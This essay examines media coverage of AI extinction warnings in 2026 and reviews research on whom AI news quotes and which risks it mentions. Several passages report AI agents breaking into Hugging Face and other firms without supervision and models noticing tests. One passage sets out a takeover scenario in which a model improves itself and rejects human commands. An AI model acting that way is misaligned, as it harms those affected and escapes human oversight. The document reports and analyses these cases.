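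Two days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk echoed him. On Monday 14 September Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's Today programme with the words "Doomsday warning!" President Trump then published six posts about AI on his network, Truth Social. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), an AFP news agency report, quoted him comparing fears of an AI takeover to the investigation of his links with Russia and to the "Global Warming Scam". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". Later he phoned a technology conference in Los Angeles during an on-stage interview with Nvidia's chief executive and told the audience by speakerphone that robots would not take over.

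Basu (2026) observed in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had recast a long and complex debate in starkly personal terms. Much of the press adopted his framing. David Muir began ABC's evening news that week with the president rejecting the warnings "even as three of the top AI rivals" agreed that it was time to slow down. The report was accurate and mentioned both sides, but it featured the president in place of the researchers and forecasters who doubt that extinction is likely, and he had given no reasons that viewers could weigh.

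### What happened to the 10%

Hubinger's estimate had four parts: the speaker, the event, its probability, and the timeframe. Several people dropped or changed at least one of them.

| Who reported it | What the audience was told | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| McGreevy, Fox Business headline | over 10%, within the next decade | nothing |
| CBS News, headline | more than 10% | no deadline |
| Maxwell, SFist headline | 10%, within ten years | "more than" became an exact figure |
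| Geoff Bennett, PBS News Hour | roughly 10%, from Coxon | wrong speaker, and "more than" became "roughly" |
| David Muir, ABC | above 10% in a decade, from "a former AI researcher" | wrong speaker |

Most of these changes are small, and a headline writer has to leave something out. Maxwell also told readers at the start that Hubinger considered current risks low, which is a more important caveat than the missing "more than". Misidentifying the speaker is a worse mistake, and it weakened the story. Muir's viewers would think the figure came from someone who had quit, when it came from someone whose job is to make Anthropic's systems safe. Bennett's guest had told him only minutes earlier that the source was one of the company's top scientists.

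The coverage also mixed up deadlines. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, around 2030, while Hubinger's figure covered the ten years to 2036. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened with three researchers warning of destruction "this decade". Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with the typical answers to a 2022 survey of AI researchers, but its questions set no ten-year limit. Coxon had reported what people in the industry believe could happen, but Forlini's headline presented this as Coxon's own claim that AI could kill everyone by 2030.

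Some writers made the story even more dramatic. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, called Hubinger the company's "safety chief" and told newsletter readers that Coxon's boss had agreed with him as he left, though Coxon worked on pretraining and Hubinger leads a different group. Newport's title presents one employee's personal estimate as a threat by the company.

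More seriously, the focus on the number drew attention away from Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, which none of the three headlines in the table mentions. He can only guess at the probability of extinction, but he is well placed to know whether Anthropic has such a plan. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, did include the statement in her summary for The Next Web. Gaydio, a British radio station, ran a story under the 10% figure that also relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had refused to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its newest model before the launch, which a reporter could check and a regulator could act on. The politician Darren Jones, who wrote a letter that Wednesday calling for a new international treaty on AI, cited Hubinger's comments.

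### What the critics alleged

The coverage drew complaints from left and right. The critics agreed that journalists had behaved badly but not on what they had done wrong.

The most common criticism was that journalists were too credulous. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign group Pull The Plug, the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) complained that journalists repeated round numbers and seldom asked for evidence. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, wrote in The Irish Times that coverage of the debate left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". In the much angrier *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, the American technology writer Karl Bode (2026) said that the New York Times had presented Coxon as a brave whistleblower although he revealed little and provided no evidence. Forlini quoted two other journalists, Taylor Lorenz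 and Ian Krietzberg, who made much the same point. Krietzberg said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he disclosed nothing private about their practices.

They were right about the word "whistleblower", which implies a disclosure. Axios also used it in the headline *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Bode was wrong to write that Coxon's main concern was that software had gone sentient and was contemplating killing everyone. Coxon's published warnings were about systems that companies might build in the next few years, and they do not depend on those systems being conscious. Bode also mocked Coxon's four months at Anthropic without mentioning his years at OpenAI, and complained that nobody had asked Coxon how he voted. Asking a forecaster about his politics would have made the coverage more personal, when its focus on one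 man was already much of the problem.

Jones was more careful and called the existential threat "very real". He feared that a stream of dramatic predictions would teach people to ignore serious risks, such as AI systems that help build biological weapons or attack infrastructure. But most of his examples of failed forecasts were promises, including Bill Gates's promise that spam would soon disappear and Mark Zuckerberg's that people would work and shop in a virtual world. Companies have an obvious reason to overpromise, so their record on promises is poor evidence about warnings from a man who has just quit.

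Other critics cared more about the choice of subject than about proof. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued in the left-wing Intercept that, whatever executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid addressing harms that AI already causes. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing and New York was restricting AI in classrooms. Marcus (2026), in *Big Tech invented AI doomsday to duck real life problems*, made the same accusation from the right for Fox News. His list of neglected problems included social media addiction, algorithmic bias and Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

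Writers with very different politics share the suspicion, but that does not make it true. A story's convenience for someone is weak evidence of their motive, and any large story coincides with other events. The AFP report on Trump's posts also covered opposition to data centres, which it called a major issue in the midterm elections, so the extinction story did not displace that issue there. Audience studies would be needed to find out whether such stories push present harms out of readers' minds.

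Conservative media critics mostly accused the television networks of spreading panic. In *Networks embrace their latest form of panic*, a Fox News column, Tim Graham (2026) complained that broadcasters offered "Forecasts, not facts". In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, published by the media-monitoring site NewsBusters, Bonilla (2026) accused the press of campaigning for regulation that would suit the AI industry. He praised CBS for letting viewers decide for themselves, which is the traditional argument for balance. The Daily Wire objected that presenters treated Coxon as a good Samaritan who had sacrificed a lucrative career.

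These critics had a point about tone, as Guthrie's opening words show, but Fox's own programmes had used the same source in much the same way. Fox Business led with the 10% figure on the morning of 9 September, nine days before Graham's column, and Bret Baier interviewed Coxon on Fox News's Special Report that day. Outlets on both sides of the party divide favoured dramatic sources, although complaints about this were partisan.

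### Whether a warning needs proof

Ramkumar gave PBS the simplest defence of the coverage. Someone who had worked at two of the top AI companies was leaving the industry and predicting major risks within a year or two, just after AI systems had broken into other companies. Colleagues still at Anthropic then agreed with him. Editors would report that sequence in any industry. If an engineer resigned from an aircraft maker saying that its next model might crash, and the firm's head of safety agreed, nobody would expect newspapers to wait for a crash before reporting it.

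Forlini thought the warning had value but wanted "receipts". She noted that Coxon had not supplied emails, screenshots, the names of leaders who should go, a project that somebody could shut down, or proposals for legislation. Lorenz warned that vague alarm would lead to "terrible policy".

Whether this demand is reasonable depends on which of Coxon's claims it concerns. His claim that the companies were acting irresponsibly was about conduct, so documents could support it. He offered less evidence for it than the headlines implied. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. Ramkumar, too, understood him to be saying that no private company could do this safely, rather than that Anthropic was unusually bad. A reporter who put his admission about Anthropic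 near the top would have given readers a fairer picture of the accusation.

His claim that AI could kill everyone is a forecast, which no screenshot can prove. Asking for proof of an event that has not happened sets a standard that every warning fails, including the ones that turn out to be right. A forecaster should still give reasons. An auditor who warns that a bank will collapse can show how much it has borrowed. Coxon and Hubinger could likewise show how much AI research the systems already do, how often models notice that they are in a test, and which alignment methods have failed. Hubinger gave one such reason when he wrote that AI was being used to build smarter versions of itself "faster than we thought". Jones replied that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that keeps building better AI. Reporters would have learned more by asking Hubinger what he had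 measured than they did from the 10%.

Some journalists asked how extinction might happen. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) set out the main scenarios that worry experts. On PBS, Bennett suggested that people who give such figures are describing a long chain of events involving much more capable systems, not a chatbot that is out to kill everybody. Ramkumar agreed and described a chain in which a model starts to improve itself, learns to reject human commands, gains the use of drones or robots, and decides that people are unnecessary to its objectives. He added that forecasters attach probabilities to these outcomes and do not necessarily think them likely. Jones's complaint therefore holds up better for the probability of extinction than for how it might happen, because it was much harder to find anyone explaining why the answer was 10% rather than 1% or 50%.

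### Whether alarm sells

Criti-hype is criticism or alarm that advertises a company's technology by taking the company's claims about its power for granted. Richard Seymour made the criti-hype charge most forcefully in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the socialist magazine Jacobin's response to the September warnings. He argued that when insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. The timing seemed to support him, since Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public and was reportedly aiming for an October listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Axios noted that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or calculated marketing.

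The argument can mean that people raise the alarm in order to sell, or that the alarm helps sales whatever they intend. The first version fits Coxon poorly. Anthropic staff must stay for six months before their shares vest, and he left after four. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. The press then overstated his independence. Ramkumar said that Coxon no longer had "skin in the game", and Forlini thought that giving up his shares protected him from the charge of profiting. But Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, which was preparing its own share sale at a reported target of more than $1 trillion. If extinction warnings raise the value of AI companies, his OpenAI equity gained too, though he also said publicly that OpenAI was acting irresponsibly, which makes it unlikely that he meant to promote the company.

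Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so the suspicion applies more strongly to them. But an advertisement would be unlikely to say that the company has no plan for controlling its future product. Both companies also have to disclose serious risks to investors before they sell shares, and those disclosures are harder to write when staff call the product a possible cause of extinction. The theory also doesn't explain warnings from people who want to stop the technology. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, which would prevent the companies from selling it. Yudkowsky was writing about extinction years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

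It fits the chief executives better. Amodei, Altman and Musk asked for a slowdown, which could protect whoever was already ahead if it bound everyone. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, has long accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that an established company shapes to hold back its rivals. Trump took the opposite view, asking why the companies would want regulation that would bankrupt them. His view also conflicts with Seymour's account of what the warnings do for business.

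Coxon described a subtler way that fear helps a company. Anthropic's staff understand the danger, he wrote, but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust no rival to be as careful. By that reasoning, the more dangerous the technology, the stronger the case for investing in the company that worries most about it. He also told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pressing ahead. People can sincerely believe such arguments and still benefit from them.

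AI shares fell in the days after the warnings. AFP linked the fall to the alarm, and Lennard conceded it. Jacobin's article countered that years of such talk have not hurt business. A few days of share prices prove little, and so does the long boom, because investors also had better products and growing revenue to consider. A proper test of the effect on sales would compare how investors value similar companies whose leaders do and do not talk about extinction, and none of the September critics tried this.

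People who dismiss the warnings can have commercial interests too. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, and its chief executive accused another industry of stirring up fear for profit. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts, who invest in technology, suggested that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop". A reporter who discounts every interested party will have few people left to quote about AI. A more useful test is whether the speaker would lose anything if people acted on the claim. By that test, Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's admission, and any executive's commitment to stop training larger models on a stated date deserve more attention than an executive's general call for caution.

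The criti-hype argument is most useful as advice to check companies' claims. A journalist who repeats that a company's AI might soon overpower humanity has accepted the company's view of how capable its AI is. By September 2026 reporters didn't have to take that view on trust. Marks based part of his warning on recent break-ins by models from several developers, and outside investigators had already documented the largest of them. A story that started from the investigators' findings would have relied less on the companies than one that started from Hubinger's number.

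### Axios and Amodei

Two months later, a second dispute turned a question about AI into a quarrel between famous people. On 25 November 2026, Axios published a scoop headlined *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. It reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, had spoken up for keeping humans in charge, though neither had named Anthropic.

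According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The views of employees at a leading AI company on this subject are news, and Amodei's old remarks were fair to report. Conflict framing, which presents a subject as a contest, made them harder to understand. Someone who says people "will" hand over power is predicting it, not saying that they "should", and may dread it. The philosophical phrase "free will" suits neither a prediction nor a recommendation. A passenger in a self-driving car hands over life-critical decisions for the journey but can still choose another way home. Once the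 story became a clash between executives, the argument was about whether Amodei held an extreme opinion. Readers still needed to know which decisions the employees had in mind and who would be able to take them back.

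## Who is quoted in AI news

The three men in that quarrel, Amodei, Altman and Wang, each run an AI company or part of one. Giving them equal space would have satisfied the norm of balance. But a reporter who had first called a judge, or a doctor whose hospital uses AI to sort patients, would have written a different story, perhaps about who is held responsible when the AI makes a mistake.

Reporters choose whom to call before they can balance a story, and that choice largely determines which views they have to balance. People tend to describe a problem in terms of the part they deal with and to suggest remedies they could carry out themselves. If a reporter calls company scientists first, the story will probably treat AI risk as an engineering problem, and anyone called later for the other side will be responding to the scientists.

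### Indexing

In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), the political scientist Lance Bennett proposed that American journalists "index" the views in the news to the range of views in mainstream government debate. When prominent officials disagree, reporters also quote outsiders whose opinions some official already shares. When officials agree, reporters leave outsiders out or show them mainly as protesters and lawbreakers.

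Bennett tested this on the New York Times's coverage of American funding for the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, from January 1983 to October 1986. Two coders read the newspaper's index entries for 2,148 news articles and editorials and recorded who expressed an opinion on the policy and whether they supported it. Of the 889 opinions in news stories, 604 came from the US government and 139 from Americans outside it, many of them candidates in the 1984 presidential primaries.

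For three years a majority in the House of Representatives opposed military aid to the contras, and so did a solid majority in opinion polls. The House gave way in 1986, after the president and paid advertisements accused opponents of being soft on communism. Opposition from outside government then almost disappeared from the Times, although the policy was still unpopular. Bennett had once pressed the NBC presenter Tom Brokaw about a similar silence over El Salvador, and Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do after Congress fell silent.

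Bennett was writing about governments, and *Unamerican Views* (Sabry, 2017) argues that his idea does not apply well outside the United States. Applying it to AI companies stretches it further. But Bennett thought journalists look to whoever has the power to influence the outcome, and for AI that is often the companies. If his idea does extend to them, a danger should get wide coverage once people inside the companies disagree about it in public. The extinction coverage of September 2026 fits this. Yudkowsky had been giving the same warning for years, but it led the evening news only after an Anthropic scientist endorsed it and rival chief executives called for a slowdown. This is only weak support, because the Hugging Face break-in could also explain the timing.

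*Revising the Indexing Hypothesis*, a study of the New York Times during the US–Libya crisis of 1985–86, distinguishes two versions of the theory. Under a proportional standard, reporters give each view space in proportion to its support among officials. Under a parametric standard, officials set only the range of views, and reporters can give any view within it as much space as they like. One worried scientist at an AI company would get a line or two under the proportional standard but could lead the bulletin under the parametric one, as Hubinger's estimate did.

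### Counts from before ChatGPT

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, studied eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles concerned new industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the unique sources came from industry, compared with 17% from universities, and most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers. The university's own summary, the Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), gave the one-third figure as a share of articles. A count of unique sources includes each person only once, so Elon Musk counted as one source although 12% of the articles referred to him.

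University scientists could in principle offer an independent view. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* searched 114 major news outlets up to September 2019 for the names of the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. In each country, ten scholars received at least 70% of the mentions and more than half of the 150 received none. How often other academics had cited a scholar made no detectable difference, but ties to industry did. The 16% of scholars with such ties received 64.8% of the mentions, so an article that quotes an executive and a professor may be quoting two people with company connections.

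The companies' press offices probably explain some of this, but companies had also been hiring the best-known academics, so the academics' fame may have led to their jobs. Journalists told the researchers that when short of time they go back to people who answer quickly and speak well. Some admitted reusing quotations from press releases or other outlets' stories, so a scientist who is quoted once is likely to be quoted again.

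For *Entraîner l'actualité* (2023), part of the international Shaping AI project, Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues used software to pick out names in 7,244 articles from five Canadian publications between 2012 and 2021, and interviewed 14 journalists. Computer scientists were the most prominent experts. One journalist asked who could be better to talk about AI than the person making it. In the French-language papers, nearly 45% of the coverage ran in the business pages.

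Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) reported in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype—not critical voices* that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles. The most-mentioned critic, with 71 mentions, was the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was known for warning that AI might threaten humanity's existence. The Canadian team thought the newspapers mainly lacked a different kind of critic, social scientists who study how AI affects workers and minorities. The category "critical voices" is therefore too broad to show which risks the newspapers covered.

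In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) coded 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. They classified sources by employer and also by whether they had a stake in the AI product under discussion, so a university researcher describing her own system counted as invested. Three quarters of the articles cited someone from a company, 17% cited a politician or government source, and only eight cited an activist.

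Among articles that cited only people invested in the product, 71% dwelt mainly on its benefits, compared with 12% of articles that cited no invested people. This doesn't show that adding a critic would change an article's tone, because the event being covered can determine both the sources and the tone. Reporters covering a product launch go to the company, while those covering the dismissal of an ethics researcher go to the researcher. Reporters can also supply the criticism themselves. Among articles that cited only invested people, 38% of those in the New York Times still emphasised the costs, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

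### Counts since ChatGPT

Nielsen wrote in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that many computer scientists and technologists privately complain that coverage is relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". He read the research as showing that industry sources tend to lead the coverage, but noted that most of the studies predated the boom in generative AI.

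In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues examined 905 articles about text-generating AI published in ten German newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and April 2024. They found 1,247 instances of a person being quoted about the technology. People from business accounted for 30.1% of these, people from science for 29.8%, and people from politics for 12%. Musk and Altman were quoted most often, but each accounted for under 3%.

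This is the best evidence against the claim that industry always dominates, but parity between business and science can mislead because each category includes people with different expertise. Lüders and colleagues also asked what kind of knowledge each speaker contributed. Of the 730 speakers with some relevant expertise, 41% knew how to build AI systems and 20% studied how they work. Another 25% discussed the ethics, and half of those were scientists. A physicist who explains why a model makes things up and a philosopher who worries about cheating in schools are both counted under science, but only the physicist can check a company's technical claims. The business category is also mixed. In the summer of 2023, about half of the businesspeople quoted used AI or were affected by it.

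Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Tech Policy Press, found a much heavier tilt towards industry in the New York Times from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in commercial technology. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society groups. She also noticed that reporters called company insiders "experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", and tended to cast outsiders as sceptics whatever they said.

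Barakat's point about labels is persuasive, because calling one person an expert and another a sceptic suggests to readers that the first understands the subject better. The 67% is harder to interpret. She doesn't say how many articles she analysed, and one of her examples is a story about a judge throwing out X's lawsuit against a group that studies online hate. Companies will appear often in a sample that includes their lawsuits.

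The British figure of 33% and the New York Times figure of 67% do not show that industry's share doubled in six years, because the first counts unique sources over eight months and the second covers the people quoted in one newspaper over three months. German papers were at 30% in an overlapping period. None of these studies establishes what the right share would be, so a high figure alone does not show distortion. The British finding that most articles followed a product or announcement is more telling, since it suggests that companies often chose the occasion for coverage as well as providing the quotations.

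*Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026), the most recent study of American newspapers, examined sources and who gets the blame. Articles in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal most often discussed the societal and economic effects of generative AI, and they placed responsibility for ethical problems on society more often than on individuals. The choice of sources matters here because a company spokesperson has an obvious reason to describe a failure as everyone's responsibility.

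### Eighteen faults

For *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan read more than 50 stories from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat and sorted the recurring faults into four groups.

| Group | Faults |
|---|---|
| Comparing AI with people | describing AI as acting by itself; pictures of robots; likening AI to human intelligence; likening its skills to human skills |
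| Exaggerated or untestable claims | hyperbole; uncritical comparison with the industrial revolution and the like; unjustified predictions; false claims of progress; misreporting what a study found; grand terms for banal operations |
| Relying on interested people | treating company spokespeople and researchers as neutral; repeating publicity material |
| Neglecting limitations | leaving them out; playing them down; attributing them to "skeptics"; ignoring the human labour involved; performance figures without caveats; calling AI an inscrutable black box |

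For a 1,500-word New York Times feature in 2019 on Bakpax, an educational product, the reporter relied almost entirely on company spokespeople, borrowed from the company's publicity and played down the work that teachers did to keep the system going. Bakpax closed in 2022. CNN reported that AI might diagnose disease as well as specialists, but the underlying study had found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices. CNN quoted an expert who said that this was the real message, but only at the end of the story.

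The list is a checklist for reporters, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't report how often each fault occurred. Some of it is also out of date. They objected to describing AI as acting without human supervision, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did act without it. They also objected that "black box" language lets developers escape responsibility for their design choices. It can, but developers' limited understanding of their own models is a large part of the alignment problem, and a reporter who avoided the subject would leave out what worries many company scientists.

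The fault most relevant to AI risk is treating company researchers as neutral. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a story quoting mainly a tool's makers is likely to overstate the tool's benefits. That rule was sensible for homework software but works much less well for alignment.

### What an employer reveals about a view of alignment

Several people who have already appeared in this account show the difficulty.

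| Speaker | Category in a typical source count | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | industry | more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade |
| Nvidia's chief executive | industry | people talk up cyber dangers because that industry has products to launch |
| Yann LeCun, for years at both Meta and New York University | industry, academic or both | almost no chance of an existential catastrophe |
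| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | academic | a 99% chance |

An article quoting Hubinger and one quoting Nvidia's chief executive would have the same industry share. In Field's survey, academics and people in industry gave similar average answers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, while the few safety researchers were far more worried. If that gap is real, a count that separates companies from universities misses the more important division, between safety researchers and their colleagues in both.

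Quoted experts also change their minds. In April 2023, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge described Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as advocates of developing and deploying AI, while noting that Bengio had just signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Hinton left Google the following month and became one of the best-known people warning about extinction. Anyone who now used the Canadian name counts to show that the press favours AI's promoters would be counting two of AI's most prominent critics as promoters.

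Studies that record speakers' views as well as their jobs can find unexpected differences between professions. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) covers 74 Swedish opinion articles published after ChatGPT appeared. Academics wrote 31 of them, including much of the writing on long-term risk. Politicians and people from non-governmental organisations never wrote about it, and computer scientists mostly did not either. The sample is small, and these people chose to write, whereas quoted sources have usually responded to a reporter. But a count by profession alone would not have shown that computer scientists wrote less about long-term risk than other academics did.

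Counts by employer can still help show whether coverage neglects the question of who should build AI. Company scientists disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, but most of them presumably think that companies like their employer should be building it. A newspaper that took nearly all its quotations on alignment from three companies could give readers the full range of opinion about the danger but hardly any disagreement about whether those companies should be in charge. Indexing predicts the same gap, since the news tends not to treat a question as disputed when powerful institutions don't dispute it.

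### A coding scheme that would settle it

To find out whether reliance on companies tilts coverage of alignment, researchers would have to code each quoted or paraphrased statement instead of each person. Most of the parts already exist in the studies above. For every statement, coders would record:

- **the speaker's position**, including employer, former employers and whether the job is in safety research, other technical work or management;
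- **the speaker's stake**, meaning whether the speaker would gain or lose if people acted on the statement;
- **the question**, separating how hard alignment is, how likely a loss of control is, when it might happen and how it ranks against present harms;
- **the answer**, with its direction, any probability and any conditions or deadline attached;
- **the grounds**, such as an experiment the speaker ran, an argument, or nothing;
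- **the treatment**, including place in the article, labels such as "expert" or "sceptic", and whether the reporter challenges the statement.

Bennett's coders recorded who voiced each opinion and its direction, and they agreed 94% of the time, but they were coding opinions about only one policy. Coding opinions on each question separately matters more for AI, because a scientist may think alignment is very hard but catastrophe is unlikely. A single scale from worried to unworried would put that scientist somewhere in the middle and record neither view.

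The analysis would then compare company speakers with everyone else on the same question. If company speakers were consistently calmer about loss of control, that would be evidence for critics who say that the press passes on corporate reassurance. If they were consistently more alarmed, that would give some support to the criti-hype charge, though it would not show why they were alarmed. Similar answers from both groups would mean that heavy reliance on companies was not skewing coverage of this dispute. Comparing both groups with a survey of researchers on the same questions would show whether reporters were choosing unusual people from either group.

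A first attempt at this might need only a few hundred articles. About 400 randomly chosen statements are enough to estimate a share to within five percentage points, and the German articles that quoted anyone on the technology averaged about two speakers each. Comparing company scientists with managers, or coverage before and after September 2026, would take more articles. Statements from the same article also tend to resemble one another, so each one adds less information.

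Getting coders to agree would be harder. When two people independently applied the German team's categories for expertise, their agreement was good enough only for tentative conclusions, and judging a speaker's stake is at least as difficult. For example, Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares but kept his OpenAI ones, and reasonable coders could disagree about what he stood to gain. The scheme would also miss people who declined to talk or whom reporters phoned but didn't quote, so researchers would need to interview the reporters too, as the Canadian team did.

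## What content studies show about risk and tone

Two complaints about AI news are easier to test than those about sources. One is that reporters write about little except extinction, and the other is that their coverage is mostly favorable to AI. Several teams have tested these complaints by sorting many articles according to the risks they mention and whether they make AI sound good or bad. The results are strong evidence against the first complaint, at least for coverage up to late 2024, and only partly support the second.

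### How a content study is made

Vicsek and colleagues, whose study of three American dailies also counted sources, searched a newspaper database for items filed under artificial intelligence and kept the 208 that discussed it in the title or first paragraph. A looser search would have brought in many more articles that mention AI in passing, which would probably have lowered the share discussing any particular risk.

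In this study, three graduate students recorded 40 features of each article. Under one coding rule, they marked a cost whether the article described it as certain or merely possible, unless the article said it was unlikely. A chatbot that gives wrong answers today and a machine that might one day end humanity therefore both count as costs. The rule prevents many disagreements among coders, but it doesn't record how likely each cost is, which is largely what people dispute about AI risk.

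Next, two or more people code the same articles separately to see whether they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading when a feature is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 articles and each finds five that mention extinction, but only one article is on both lists. They disagree about eight articles, so their raw agreement is 92%, even though they rarely pick the same article. Researchers therefore often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example the observed disagreement is 0.08 and the disagreement expected by chance is about 0.095, so alpha is 0.16. Researchers usually want 0.8 or more, and Vicsek's coders generally exceeded that.

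A high alpha shows that coders apply the rules consistently, but they can agree perfectly on a category that combines things that don't belong together.

Many researchers now use a language model to code most of their articles, because tens of thousands are too many to read by hand. To check the model, they compare its answers with human coding of the same few hundred items. Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that the human coders agree with. Recall is the share of the human coders' positive answers that the model also finds. The F1 score combines the two (twice their product, divided by their sum), so a model can't score well by flagging everything. Some researchers also compare manual and automated results for the same debate, as Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker did in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*.

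### How much AI news mentions extinction

The most direct evidence comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). They searched a public database of online news for 41 terms, including "chatbot" and "facial recognition", and collected links to English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. After they removed corporate blogs and outlets without a usable political rating, 163,314 links remained. They managed to download 42,853 of the articles, from 27 countries.

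OpenAI's GPT-4o, which did most of the reading, classified 32,439 of the articles as describing some effect of AI, good or bad, and identified at least one negative effect in 16,312 of those. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the negative effects into categories by hand, with close agreement (alpha = 0.97), and the model then sorted all 47,731.

Of the 16,312 articles, 50.6% mentioned a societal risk, such as lost jobs or political manipulation. Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination, appeared in 32.9%. Cognitive risks, which include relying too much on AI, appeared in 14.2%, and content safety risks, such as hate speech, in 8.3%. Existential risk appeared in 7.24% and environmental risk in 1.9%. An article could fall into more than one category.

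The 7.24% comes to about 1,180 articles, and what it implies about the press depends on the total it is a share of.

| The 1,180 or so articles as a share of | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| articles reporting a negative effect of AI | 16,312 | 7.2% |
| articles reporting any effect of AI | 32,439 | 3.6% |
| all the articles collected | 42,853 | 2.8% |

All three shares are correct, but they measure different things. About one in 14 articles that reported something bad about AI mentioned existential risk, compared with about one in 36 of all the AI articles. The choice of figure can make the press look either obsessed with extinction or neglectful of it. The one-in-36 figure is a little unfair to the press, because the 41 search terms include "virtual reality" and "driverless car", and articles on those topics would rarely have reason to discuss human extinction.

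The number of articles in the numerator is also less clear-cut than it looks, because an article counts whether extinction is its whole subject or gets one sentence near the end. The researchers' category also includes misaligned AI in general and wars that follow a loss of control over AI systems.

The model's scores were weak overall, with an average F1 of 0.60 across the categories. It recognised only about five of the 97 statements that the human coders had marked as describing no harm. It did much better on existential risk, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.95. Of the 38 existential risks that the coders found in the test sample, the model identified 36, but it also wrongly flagged about 12 other statements, for a total of about 48.

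That would be a serious overcount if it held throughout, but it probably makes little difference to the comparison between risks. The model also overcounted societal risks in the test sample, by about 19% compared with 26% for existential risks, so correcting both would hardly change the seven-to-one ratio between them. Existential risks also made up similar shares of the statements that people coded by hand (3.6%) and those the model coded in the full collection (3.5%). However, the researchers' published instructions for the model define existential threats as inequalities in access to AI, apparently because someone pasted in the definition of a different category. If they used that version, the model must have classified statements by the label rather than the definition.

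A bigger uncertainty is that the team could download only 26.2% of the articles they had links for. The rest were behind paywalls or sign-up pages, or had disappeared. Subscription papers can afford specialist reporters, who might write about alignment more often or might treat talk of extinction more sceptically, but the study can't show which.

Even so, it is the best available evidence on whether extinction stories crowd out present harms. Over these 34 months, privacy problems appeared in 13.6% of the articles that reported a negative effect and discrimination in 13.0%, each nearly twice the share for existential risk. Economic harms appeared in about a quarter. This weakens critics' claim that talk of extinction pushed such harms out of the news. The critics have a better case on environmental harm, which appeared about a quarter as often as existential risk. Allaham and colleagues found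 that gap perplexing, given how much energy and water AI uses.

Differences between regions and political camps were modest. Existential risk appeared in 6.7% of North American articles on AI's harms and 9.0% of European ones, and in 9.1% of those from right-leaning outlets against 6.8% from left-leaning ones. The share was much higher, at 23.1%, in right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand, but that group had very few articles. Its reported percentages are exactly what three and eight articles out of 13 would give.

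### The same category, different fears

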